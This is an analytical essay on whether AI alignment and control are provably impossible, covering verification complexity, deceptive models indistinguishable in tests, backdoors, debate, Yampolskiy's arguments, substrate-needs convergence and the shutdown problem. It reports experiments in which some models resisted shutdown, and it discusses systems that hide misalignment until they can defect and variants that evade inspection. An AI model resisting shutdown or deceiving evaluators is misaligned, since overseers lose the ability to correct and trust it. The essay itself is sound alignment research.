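Agarwal (2026) applies results like these to alignment in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Deciding whether a feedforward network has a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable, as Rice's theorem suggests. Gumbau Mezquita describes a trilemma in which no verifier can be always right, able to certify every safe system, and fast at once. A developer with only one system to certify can do without a verifier that certifies every safe system, as long as it certifies theirs.

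### Yao's alignment trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws the most sweeping conclusion from this kind of mathematics, that alignment is impossible. Yao argues that as AI systems become more capable, they can do more damage, so people will tolerate fewer errors, while checking becomes harder. Yao presents five mathematical barriers and calls each one sufficient to show impossibility.

Yao argues that perfect safety through machine learning is a logical contradiction. The argument is that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for acting well in the world. But a network learns a rule from examples that mark out its boundaries, and choosing those examples would take the complete rule. The same reasoning would prove that no network can learn to read handwriting, yet networks do learn it from examples that leave out most cases, because they generalise.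 Examples cannot guarantee that a network will never make an error, so Yao's argument only applies to people who demand that guarantee.

The proof that verification is coNP-complete starts from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables. Yao builds a policy, meaning a rule from inputs to actions, that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values, and deciding whether a formula is true in every case is a known coNP-complete problem. The proof still works if some errors are allowed, as long as the allowed error rate is below 2^-m.

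Once m reaches 30, the proof no longer covers a practical standard of one error in a billion, because 2^-m is below that rate. For smaller m there are at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. Yao is therefore wrong to say that the proof covers this standard for any sufficiently complex system.

Sampling can also meet such a standard. If a system makes no errors on n randomly chosen inputs, people can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Three billion trials without an error would give the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, however complicated the network is.

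Yao replies that averages aren't reassuring when a capable misaligned system will search for the rare situations where safety fails. That is a good reason to care about the worst inputs, but coNP-completeness concerns the hardest systems to verify, and a given system may not be one of them. Someone could build a hard one deliberately. Yao describes a policy with a backdoor tied to a secret cryptographic key, where verifying safety would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. But as with Pérez-Acle's adversarial programs, a gatekeeper can refuse any system that comes without a proof of safety.

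### Do safe systems have measure zero?

Yao also argues that safe systems are too rare to find. One can treat a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as the coordinates of a point in a very large space. Yao claims that the points for robustly safe networks together have measure zero. Measure generalises length, area and volume. For example, a line across a dartboard has zero area, so a dart that lands at a random point has zero chance of landing exactly on it.

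Yao's proof that safe networks have measure zero fails. Yao counts a network as safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and assumes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. If a network has a margin of 2ε, then by continuity every network close enough to it has a margin above ε and is also safe, so the safe networks fill a region with positive volume. Yao claims that some arbitrarily small change will push the margin below ε, but this is only true if the margin was exactly ε to begin with. Even if there were an unsafe network arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe networks would not necessarily have measure zero. Every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely irrational.

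The paper's own simulation supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability under the 1% threshold, but if the safe set had measure zero, random draws should never hit it. Two related theorems assume that safe behaviour is rare instead of proving it. One assumes that exactly one of N possible behaviours is safe, which makes the safe fraction 1/N, though most requests have many safe answers. The other takes as an axiom that the safe set is thin.

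A correct proof would not settle the matter either, because almost any exactly specified behaviour can have measure zero. Suppose a network multiplies its input by its only parameter, w, and is supposed to double numbers. Only w = 2 does this exactly, and a random draw from the real numbers between 0 and 10 has zero chance of hitting it. Training instead measures the error on examples and moves w in the direction that reduces it. If w starts at 0 and each step halves the remaining distance, w is within 2 × 10^-15 of the target after 50 steps.

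Yao estimates that finding a safe network with a million parameters by random sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts. This doesn't show that training would fail, because random sampling would be just as hopeless for finding a network that writes grammatical English, and developers routinely train those. Yao's better argument is that training for capability works against safety, because it rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. But Yao supports this with just a sketch of a mechanism, and only experiments could show whether training behaves that way.

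### Two hypotheses that fit every test

Tests are informative about situations that resemble them, but researchers have never tested a language model that really had power over humanity, so they have to extrapolate from simulations. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues from this that no research can expose a misaligned model until it misbehaves. He made the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* in January 2025. Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell people the truth until it gains power over them on a particular date, and then to lie. Everything the model does before that date fits both rules, and there are infinitely many such alternatives.

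Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the argument mathematically in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Evaluators observe a finite set of interactions. Each hypothesis about the system's alignment fixes the probability of every action, given the interaction so far and any signal about whether a test is under way. If two hypotheses give the same probabilities in every tested interaction but different ones elsewhere, they give the same probability to every possible set of test results, so no rule for interpreting the results can distinguish between them.

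The proof takes a few lines because the premise that such a pair exists already contains nearly all of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. It applies when nothing else, such as a built-in tendency to generalise one way rather than another, determines what the system does outside the tests.

In a toy example of how testing can fail, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half the layouts in real use do. Three agents all look safe in the tests. In real use, one avoids the lava everywhere, another depends on the guardrails and falls in without them, and a third uses the guardrails as a cue and takes a risky shortcut when they are missing.

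If the argument demands certainty, it rules out much more than knowledge of AI. *The Kripkenstein Paradox* (Yablo, 2011), a handout for philosophy students, sets out three puzzles about extrapolation. David Hume asked why the future should resemble the past. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two words give different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Saul Kripke asked what makes it the case that a speaker means green and not grue.

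Arvan's example of a model that is truthful until midnight is a version of the grue problem, in which the evidence so far fits both the hypothesis that a pattern will continue and the hypothesis that it will change at some later time. If that possibility means nobody can know that a model is aligned, it also means nobody can know that a bridge will stand tomorrow. The argument also undermines Arvan's own remedy, which is to govern AI systems as societies govern people, through incentives and deterrence. Any record of systems responding to deterrence also fits the hypothesis that they will stop responding next year. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this kind of problem as "a structural feature of inference from finite evidence", and says that researchers need extra assumptions to choose between hypotheses that fit the same evidence.

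*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) argues that designing a model so that it tends to learn the right rule would not show that it can follow new rules. It also points out that a community keeps correcting a speaker who misuses a word, while a benchmark only records past judgements about a fixed set of cases. This is a reason to keep checking a system after release, although that would not help if the first serious failure were irreversible.

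Deliberate deception makes it harder to choose between hypotheses that fit the same test results. Unlike an emerald, whose colour does not depend on who is looking, a misaligned system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well until it can safely stop. The hypothesis that it is doing this is simple and does not need an arbitrary date. Repeating the same kind of test doesn't help if the system can recognise it, and some current models do notice when they are being tested.

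Suppose that, before testing, researchers give a 60% probability to a system being aligned, 30% to it being misaligned in a way that the tests would expose, and 10% to it being misaligned and hiding it. If the system passes every test, the second possibility is ruled out. The probability of alignment rises to 60/70, or about 86%, and that of hidden misalignment rises to about 14%. The tests were useful, but alignment is still only six times as likely as hidden misalignment, and passing more tests of the same kind would not change that ratio. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends the right standard here, which is to treat a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. A test that a deceptive system would be certain to pass is not severe.

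Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how differently a system can then act in tests and in real use. If the system's observations carry I nats of information (a nat is a unit like a bit) about which of the two it is in, the probability of any kind of action can differ by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Ruling out a difference of one in a million would require I to be below 5 × 10^-13. An opportunity to do harm that comes up in one real conversation in a million, and in no test, hardly raises I.

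### Ways around the worst case

Developers can choose systems that are easy to check. For example, the method of Katz and colleagues takes little compute when few units need splitting, so developers could train networks to have few such units. Gumbau Mezquita holds that only narrow systems can keep a certificate of safety, because they stay within simple theories such as Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which has a general decision procedure. But one pass through a ReLU network can be expressed in Tarski's theory however skilled the network is, so his distinction between narrow and general systems does not determine how much capability people would have to give up.

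Developers can also choose a narrower goal. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of two papers for the AAAI 2026 conference, reports that aligning a system with "all human values" is intractable even in best-case scenarios. The main lower bound does not apply to corrigibility, roughly a disposition to accept correction, and the second paper gives explicit limits on the probability that corrigibility fails.

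Reading a system's internals bears directly on Arvan's argument. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that governing advanced AI requires checking internal alignment as well as behaviour. Chemists know that emeralds are green because of traces of metals such as chromium, and that nothing in the crystal responds to dates. This is a better reason to reject grue than any number of green emeralds. Similarly, a network that will lie after a certain date must contain something that responds to the date, and its parameters can be inspected beforehand. Arvan objects that research on internals also covers only a tiny share of possible situations. That is true of measurements taken while the model runs, but the parameters determine what it will do in every situation. The certified-system reading requires all obtainable evidence to fit a misaligned system equally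 well, but two networks that behave alike in tests can still differ inside.

Nobody can yet read parameters that well. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment and not a habit specific to the tests. Several explanations may fit the same internal measurements. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a modest position in which researchers use features to predict and control a model without claiming that those features are the model's real concepts. A cryptographic backdoor like Yao's might defeat inspection altogether, though there is no evident reason why ordinary training would produce one.

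People could also accept a probability instead of a proof, as they do with aircraft. Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to get numerical guarantees. Großmann objects that these guarantees hold only if the world model is accurate, which is a strong assumption in an open environment. Filters and monitors can add to the assurance, but theorems rule out any efficient filter or monitor that catches every harm from every system.

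### Checking a claim by asking questions

Interactive proofs directly answer a major reason for pessimism, the idea that people cannot check the claims of a system more capable than they are. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak checker, who can ask follow-up questions and choose them at random. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that such a checker can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would need. This class of claims, called PSPACE, contains NP and coNP, so it includes the claim that a network is safe on every input of a given length.

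Suppose that an input is 320 bits, or 40 characters of text, and that the prover claims that no input is unsafe.

1. Both sides write the network's computation as a polynomial f, with a variable for each bit of the input and of the intermediate results. It equals 1 if the bits record a genuine run that ends in an unsafe output, and 0 otherwise. The claim is that f adds up to 0 over all settings of the bits. They work with remainders after division by a prime larger than 2^320, so that a positive count cannot pass for zero.
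2. The prover adds up f over every variable except the first and sends the result, a polynomial g in that one variable. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 0.
3. The checker picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value g(r) in the same way, with the first variable fixed at r and the second left open.
4. They continue until every variable has a random value. The checker then works out f at that single point and compares it with the prover's last figure.

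A prover who lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial in step 2. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random r almost certainly leaves the prover with another false value to defend. This repeats each round until the checker's own calculation exposes the lie. With a trillion variables and polynomials of degree 1,000, the chance that the checker misses the lie is below one in 10^80.

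The checker's work grows with the size of the network's computation rather than with the number of possible inputs. But unless the network has some structure that allows a shortcut, the prover has to add up more than 10^96 terms, which no physical machine could do, even a superhuman one. The theorem shows that the checker's weakness is not the obstacle, but it does not reduce the prover's work.

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adapted the idea to alignment. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. If one claims that a network is safe on every input, the other wins by naming an unsafe input, which the judge can check by running the network on it. In a longer argument, the opponent attacks the step that looks weakest and the other side defends it in smaller steps, until they disagree about something the judge can check. If both sides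 play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed versions of debate in which an honest debater needs much less computation than a dishonest opponent may use.

A debate can still reach the wrong verdict if the opponent cannot find the unsafe input, or if both systems are misaligned and benefit from hiding it. The theorems also require a question with a definite answer, so until someone specifies alignment, the theorems apply most directly to narrower questions, such as whether a program can ever open a forbidden file.

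## Must a more capable system escape human control?

Even if people could check a system thoroughly before switching it on, they might lose control of it later because it outwits them or changes as it runs. Some writers argue that any system much more capable than people must eventually escape in one of these ways. Most of them defend something like the existence reading. Their arguments rest on the gap in ability between people and machines, or on the passage of time, and require little or no computability theory.

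### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under one type, the car stops in the middle of the highway.

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
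| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it believes a workout would do the passenger good |

The car decides more and the passenger less with each row of the table. Yampolskiy claims none of the four types gives people both safety and control with 100% certainty.

He offers a paradox against explicit control, modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". Someone gives the system the order "Disobey!" The system can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. So no system can follow every order that people can phrase.

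No system can follow the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it, but people can still have useful control over a system that can't follow every order. A calculator can't divide by zero, and people rely on it for other calculations. Yampolskiy counts a tic-tac-toe program as fully controllable, though it can't follow "Disobey!" either. The paradox also needs a language in which an order can refer to obedience. An emergency brake accepts only one order, so nobody can use it to say "disobey". Designers who want a dependable stop button can limit it in the same way, whatever else the system understands.

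His better objection to obedient systems is that people give bad orders. If the system obeys everyone, a malicious user can do great harm with it. If it refuses malicious orders, everyone else loses some freedom to use it as they see fit. This is a real trade-off, but the system could refuse many orders to act and still accept almost any order to stop, since a malicious order to stop usually does much less damage.

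Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticising an old proposal of Yudkowsky's, that a superintelligence should do what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He argues that these improved humans would have different values from ours, so a system that served them would be in conflict with the people alive now. They might even decide that nobody should have children. He adds that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, or it would be no use to us. This confuses values with knowledge, since a doctor who wants exactly what the patient wants, a cure, is useful because she knows more about medicine.

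Most developers are trying to build something like implicit or aligned control. Yampolskiy gives these two types a few sentences, describing them as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. In the comments on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper, one reader objected that this dismisses everything between two extremes without an argument. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary undersold the paper's most important part, its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

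### Can people control something smarter than they are?

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can predict a superintelligence, but his proof only rules out predicting every decision it makes. If a person could do that, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which is impossible because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. People could still predict some of its decisions. Similarly, a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen without being able to play as well as the grandmaster. Yampolskiy himself says that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance.

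He argues similarly that people cannot fully understand such a system, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have far more. But people don't usually understand things by matching them state for state. A mechanical counter with enough digits has more possible states than any brain, yet one sentence can explain how it works. Whether a superhuman system would have short descriptions of the behaviour people care about is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how people build the system.

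The survey includes a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within limits, as a thermostat does for a room. Conant and Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Von Wendt and Ellen add in their summary that people can't model superintelligent systems, so they can't control them. But the theorem describes only the best regulators, and what a regulator has to model depends on what it has to keep steady. A thermostat contains no model of the air currents. Ashby also pointed out that a regulator that reacts to errors can never be perfect, because an error has to occur before it can react. Thermostats still keep houses warm, but the comparison fails if the first error is a catastrophe, which is the case that worries Yampolskiy.

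Yampolskiy's broadest argument is a regress. Whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as smart, so people would first need something even smarter to control that. This assumes that controlling a system always means outsmarting it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, point out that designers have the advantage of deciding what goals the system has. A system that isn't trying to escape doesn't need a smarter one to control it.

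Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a baby, who doesn't control the much more intelligent adults looking after it. He finds that position unattractive for humanity, and many people would agree. But the adults are roughly aligned with the baby, so losing control is different from being unable to build an aligned system. Even a sound proof that people can't control a superintelligence would not show that an aligned one can't exist.

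Yampolskiy also limits his argument to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to future work. He tries to prove only that complete control with complete safety is impossible, and he still thinks people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts". That is consistent with his claim that no safe design exists only because he counts anything less than 100% safe as unsafe.

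### Zero bugs for a hundred years

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, analyzes a version of the argument that Yampolskiy made in conversation, which depends on how long control must last. In its account, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs and to stay that way for a hundred years or more. Nobody has managed this with any complex software, and there would be no second chance. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, which would undermine any guarantee about its properties.

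The requirement is too strict, because only catastrophic failures matter here. As in Großmann's calculation about repeated uses, any constant yearly risk of a catastrophic failure makes one nearly certain eventually. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all future time is below 2%. No known law sets a minimum yearly risk for AI the way physics rules out perpetual motion. Whether the risk falls depends on whether people and their systems get better at catching errors faster than new errors appear. The argument about code stored elsewhere shows that a system could store it there, but an aligned system would have no reason to do so against people's wishes.

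### The prediction problem

In an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that alignment depends on the more basic problem of prediction. To know that a system is aligned, people have to predict enough about its behaviour to know whether running it will tend to lead to acceptable outcomes. This may be impossible if the system is more intelligent than they are. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that intelligence is closely tied to the ability to predict, so a system that a less intelligent one could easily predict would not be very intelligent.

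People can sometimes predict the outcome of a more capable system's actions without predicting the actions themselves. For example, a spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that an engine will beat a beginner without being able to predict any of its moves. This prediction becomes safer as the engine gets stronger. In the rating system that chess players use, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 0.91 with a gap of 400 points and 0.99 with a gap of 800.

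Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this reply using the example of the Go program AlphaGo. They agree that nobody needs to predict every output. But the reply assumes that people know what the system is trying to do, and they think the same problem arises again under each account of what a goal is.

- A goal may be a summary of behaviour, in the sense that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them. Then people need to predict the behaviour before they can know the goal.
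- A goal may be something that a system learns in training. Suppose a robot learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. When someone gives it access to red paint, it may start painting the floor, because what it learned was to prefer red floors.
- A goal may be something that engineers build in directly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this would solve the prediction problem, but they call it a technological fantasy.

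They are right that knowing a system is good at reaching its goals doesn't reassure people who don't know the goals. But this difficulty doesn't come from the gap in ability, since the robot with the paint is no smarter than its makers. Arvan and Santos-Grueiro describe the same difficulty of working out from tests what a system will do in new situations, and it would exist even for a system less intelligent than people. The objection to built-in goals is about present technology and doesn't show that they are impossible in principle.

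They also offer an argument meant to cover any sufficiently intelligent system.

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation. It has to weigh the reasons to find out where they lead.
2. If a method existed for predicting whether the system is safe, the system could use the method on itself, because the method would have to be simpler than the system. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance.
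3. So no such method can exist.

The argument uses the word "result" ambiguously. Like the program that can display only digits, a chess engine that discards illegal moves as its last step is partly predictable. It can't determine which move it will play without computing it, but if it could read its own code, it could determine in advance that the move will be legal. Premise 1 is plausible if "result" means the exact decision, but a safety method doesn't have to reveal that. If "result" includes any fact about the decision, such as that it is legal, the premise is false.

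Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that people often predict their own decisions with high probability, such as not having ice cream for dinner, so the argument doesn't rule out predicting that a system is very probably safe. They reply that, with stakes this high, the probability would need a provable margin of error, and that the Conant–Ashby theorem may prevent this. They also mention a predictor that uses more computation than the AI without being intelligent, but dismiss it as purely speculative. A program that tries every possible input would be such a predictor. Though impractical, it shows that predicting a system doesn't require more intelligence than the system has.

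In a shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn calls the argument from intuitions about deliberation inessential and relies on the need for prediction and on the halting problem. A commenter answered that most alignment researchers had already given up on guarantees. Kuhn replied that people should become more pessimistic about alignment once they see that it requires prediction, however pessimistic they already are. That only follows for people who hadn't already included this difficulty in their estimate.

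### Selection inside the machine

An aligned system might also drift away from its goals. Forrest Landry developed an argument that this is inevitable, and Remmelt Ellen has explained it in many forum posts. They call it substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material a system is made of. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo summarises the argument in nine steps, which can be shortened to six.

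1. No system, however intelligent, can sense and model everything around it. If it repairs, upgrades or copies itself, some of the effects will be ones it didn't foresee.
2. Because of these effects, some parts of the system will start to act in ways that favour their own growth.
3. Natural selection favours those parts, because they last longer and spread more than parts that serve the system's original goals.
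4. Stopping this would take more control than any system can have.
5. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and machines have the competitive advantage.
6. So the system will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever its original goals were.

Petillo compares the process to cancer. Cells that multiply at the body's expense keep appearing, and the immune system destroys most of them, but a few survive and kill the patient without any plan to do so. Likewise, a superintelligence could want to protect people and still fail, because its own parts would be evolving in ways it couldn't fully control.

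Step 1 is true of any system and doesn't prove much. Steps 2, 4 and 5 are empirical premises, and the argument depends most on step 4, as its defenders and critics agree. Petillo aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and says that proving step 4 is beyond the scope of the summary. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender replied that the proof uses unfamiliar language and that readers have to understand the shape of the argument first.

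Petillo supports step 4 with an analogy. Gas in a container is predictable because the random movements of its molecules average out. The paths of three bodies orbiting one another are not, because tiny errors in the calculation grow exponentially. Petillo argues that if the world is more like the three bodies, a superintelligence can't control the effects of its actions. But people can steer things whose long-term path they can't predict. If the error in a spacecraft's position doubles every day and its navigators correct the course every hour, the error grows by about 3% between corrections, so it never gets large.

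The same reasoning applies to selection. Suppose that in each generation the self-serving parts of a system grow by 10% relative to the rest, and inspections remove a fraction c of them. Their share shrinks if 1.1 × (1 − c) is less than 1, so control can work without being perfect, as long as inspections remove more than about 9% of these parts each generation. The main danger is a variant that inspections never detect, because c is then zero and any growth advantage lets it spread. Selection then favours the variants that escape notice.

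Several readers disputed step 4 in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that small errors need not build up, because engineers keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups, and a superintelligence should be better at this. Another imagined 100 layers of defence, each able to report a fault in any other. If each layer independently missed 10% of faults, a fault would get past all of them one time in 10^100. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the layers share a blind spot, adding layers can't bring the risk below that.

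The defenders accept that digital systems can correct copying errors very reliably, but they worry about changes that come from learning, new hardware and new connections between parts. They give the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, although the company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it and had already seen two fatal crashes of the same model. They argue that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and that as a system becomes more intelligent, its complexity grows faster than its capacity for control. Petillo calls that last claim central to the theory and says its mathematics is beyond his understanding. The Boeing case shows that failures never stop completely, but step 4 requires them to accumulate. More complexity also doesn't always mean less control. Any cell can turn cancerous, and elephants have many times more cells than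 people, but they don't get cancer more often.

Other readers asked how long the process would take, since it is no reason to avoid building AI if it takes longer than humanity would otherwise have survived. Landry estimates under 500 years. One reader pointed out that a superintelligence that cared about people would also notice the danger, and could stop modifying itself or shut itself down. The defenders replied that it might not notice until it had spread too far to stop safely, and that someone else would build a system without such restraint.

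That reply is about competition between developers, not about what is possible in principle. The theory's scope is also narrow. *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes the theory as covering fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, and claims that none can be compatible with biological life. A system that outperformed people at every intellectual task but relied on them for chips and electricity would not be self-sufficient. So even if every step of the argument were correct, it would not prove the existence reading for superhuman systems in general.

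### An off-switch that the system leaves alone

People could recover from many mistakes if they could always turn the system off. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, describes what this would require. The system should tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. None of the designs the paper examined clearly met all these conditions.

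In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley set a simpler task. The system should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that agents satisfying certain axioms of rational choice will fail at this in many situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the axioms. They require, for example, that preferences be transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and that a higher chance of a better outcome be at least as good as a lower chance of it. The agent must also care only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

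Suppose an agent expects a result worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. If the agent doesn't interfere, the button has a 50% chance of being pressed, so the agent expects 7. If it cuts the chance to 10%, it expects 9.4. If it raises the chance to 90%, it expects 4.6. So it interferes to make a press less likely. If the two values were swapped, it would try to get the button pressed. It is certain to leave the button alone only if it values the two results equally.

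A designer could try to make an agent value being shut down and staying on equally, but the tie would have to hold in every situation the agent meets. If both are worth 10 to the agent and something raises the value of being shut down to 11, the agent will prefer to be shut down.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it shows a catastrophe to be likely, because an agent's preferences can change when people ask it to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be harmful. Suppose an AI system thinks that an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting is worth 4 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Letting people choose is worth 9 if they know which case they are in and stop the system only when the action would be harmful. This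 idea, which comes from work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, requires no change to the axioms, but the system must care about what people want, be uncertain about it, and trust their judgement. A system that is sure it knows better no longer has this reason to defer.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved that a trained agent can be unlikely to prefer shutdown in a new situation, assuming it is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces another set that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. With 99 such states, the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most about 1%. Thorstad rejects the assumption, arguing that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely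 to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

Experiments show some resistance to shutdown, but little that resembles either theorem. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that telling three models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. The models seem to have been finishing their assigned task, and nothing important depended on it. All the models tested are older ones, and a system hiding its aims would also comply in a test like this.

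### Dropping an axiom

Thornley's theorem would not apply to an agent that dislikes interfering with the shutdown button for its own sake, because such an agent violates one of the theorem's assumptions. But Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to have this dislike reliably.

Thornley proposes building agents with incomplete preferences. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it is shut down at the same time. If shutdown comes at noon, it prefers five coins to four, but it has no preference between any number of coins with shutdown at noon and any number with shutdown at midnight. Adding a coin to one side would break an exact tie, but it doesn't create a preference here, so designers don't have to keep the two sides equal in value. Resisting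 shutdown usually takes resources, and this agent has no reason to use them that way.

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this by following a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already given up.

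Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave roughly as Thornley proposes. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. They learned to choose between game lengths almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they got.

Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. He compares them to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that either way they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, so they shouldn't pay. The agents similarly ignore their power to change how long they run. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 99, an agent that chooses between them at random gets 50 on average, while one that always delays shutdown gets 99. The loss has no upper limit in absolute terms, but it arises only where an agent can change how long it runs. It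 may be acceptable in a system that people need to be able to turn off.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up another standard axiom, the Archimedean one, under which enough small benefits can outweigh any large one. Without it, obeying a shutdown instruction could matter more than any amount of success at other tasks. Such a system, though, might neglect all its work for a one-in-a-billion improvement in the shutdown button's reliability. Designers could avoid this by forbidding the system to interfere with the button, without giving it the goal of keeping the button working. But then it would have no reason to repair a broken button, as Soares and colleagues wanted it to do.

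## What evidence suggests that alignment is possible?

People might lose control of a superhuman system and still be safe if its goals were good for them. On the existence reading, "unsolvable" means that no such system is possible, so one possible example would refute the claim. The most direct examples start from people, some of whom are already both intelligent and kind.

### A fast simulation of good people

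No known law of physics prevents a computer from reproducing what a human brain does. Suppose a computer ran detailed simulations of a hundred people, chosen for their wisdom, kindness and scientific talent, at 10,000 times normal speed. Together they would do a million years of thinking each year. They would outperform the best humans at most intellectual tasks and would still care about people. Nobody knows how to build this, but whether an aligned AI could exist depends only on what logic and the laws of nature allow.

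Speed is a limited kind of superhuman ability. No amount of extra time would teach a dog calculus, and there may be ideas that no person could reach in a million years. But a superhuman system only has to outperform the best humans on most intellectual tasks, and a team that could do a century of research in four days would do that. If "superhuman" instead means having ideas beyond any human mind, the simulation doesn't refute the narrower claim that no aligned system can exist above some higher level of ability.

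The simulated people might also change, since nobody has lived for 10,000 years and so long a life might alter even a very kind person. Operators could limit this by starting each simulation from the same saved copy, stopping it after one subjective year (about 53 minutes) and passing its notes to the next copy, though the notes might still carry a slow change of outlook from copy to copy. Power is a harder problem, because a person who hasn't changed may act differently once nobody can stop them. But on these grounds the existence reading would be true only if every possible mind went wrong when it gained enough power, and history shows only that many people do.

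A second example is a table that lists every input a system could receive, each with a response that is both brilliant and good for people. A machine that looked up its responses in this table would be superhuman and aligned by construction. Nobody could build it, because even short inputs would need far too many rows. But it shows that "aligned" and "superhuman" don't contradict each other, as long as every situation has at least one acceptable response. There may be none where people want incompatible things, but that problem isn't specific to AI.

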